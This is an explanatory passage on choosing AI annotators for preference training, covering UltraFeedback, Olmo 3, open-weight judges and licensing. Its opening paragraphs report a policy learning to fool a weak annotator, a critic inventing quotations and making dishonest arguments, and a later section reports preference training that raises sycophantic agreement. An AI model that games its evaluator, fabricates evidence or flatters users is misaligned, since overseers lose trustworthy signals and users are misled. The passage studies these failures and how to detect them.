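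The researchers also tested a weaker annotator by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. The policy learned to fool this annotator sooner, and the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the policy reply to the critique raised accuracy nearly to the level that the normal annotator reached with a single critique. Extra rounds can therefore make up for some weakness in an annotator, although the arguments were often dishonest.

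These results come from mathematics, where each answer is either right or wrong. The researchers expect annotators to find it harder to resist persuasion on questions of taste or values. Debate also slowed training, because half of each batch went to the critic and the model had to learn in smaller steps.

A weak, fixed annotator therefore rules out long training on new responses unless there is another check on the result. Ordinary DPO on fixed pairs avoids this problem. For longer training, a developer can replace the annotator as the policy improves. Another option is to have people label a sample of new responses at regular intervals, and to stop training when the annotator's agreement with their labels falls.

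### Which annotators open projects use

For several years, much of the preference data for open models depended on closed annotators. The best-known example is *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to annotate 255,864 responses to 63,967 instructions. The responses came from 17 models, including GPT-4 itself. The researchers chose an AI annotator because human feedback was too expensive to collect on this scale, and because they expected AI feedback to get better as models improved.

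The annotation prompts would have given an annotator that followed instructions poorly many chances to go wrong. GPT-4 had to score four responses at a time, with separate scores for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used a written description of each score from 1 to 5 and justified every score. A reward model trained only on this data agreed with people on 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human-labeled datasets. Adding other open preference data raised this to 71.0%.

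Later projects adopted both UltraFeedback's data and its method. *Olmo 3* describes the preference pipelines of two earlier open models, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, as UltraFeedback-style, and nearly 33,000 of its own 200,000 prompts for preference training come from UltraFeedback. Models trained on such labels inherit the annotator's preferences, including any bias. When Geng and colleagues relabeled their delta-learning pairs with GPT-4o, the resulting model's responses were about 200 characters longer than those of the model trained with the size rule.

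Recent open projects have chosen different annotators. *Olmo 3* used delta learning and no annotator for its reasoning models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the data for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model without long reasoning had 125,000 pairs from delta learning, 125,000 labeled by a GPT model and 10,000 from longer conversations. A closed annotator therefore still supplied about half of the single-turn labels.

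Leaving out the annotator risks making the model more sycophantic. The same study found that preference training more than doubled how often the Olmo model sycophantically agreed with users, and that training on the delta-learning pairs alone led to more of this behavior than training on the GPT-labeled pairs alone. Unlike the size rule, an annotator can prefer the smaller model's response when it is less sycophantic.

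Open-weight annotators are another option, and they need not be weak. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the reference annotator for training smaller ones. The paper chose this model because anyone can download it and read its reasoning, and because it reasons and follows instructions well. Open projects can also publish their annotation prompts, as *Apertus 1.5* did, so that others can check what the annotator was told to do.

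### Licenses

Licenses can rule out an annotator even when its labels are good enough. The prompts in a preference dataset, the models that wrote the responses and the model that labeled them may each have their own terms. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Toyota Research Institute, stated that they used their GPT-4 and Claude data only for scientific evaluation and that the institute did not use data from OpenAI or Anthropic internally. *Olmo 3* reports removing examples with non-commercial or unclear licenses from its fine-tuning data, and *Apertus 1.5* lists the license of every dataset it used.

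Terms differ between providers and can change, and a model that is free to download may still have restrictions on how its output is used. Before labeling begins, a developer should read the current terms for the annotator and for the models that wrote the responses, and keep a copy with the data. Finding a restriction afterward could mean labeling the whole dataset again with a different model.
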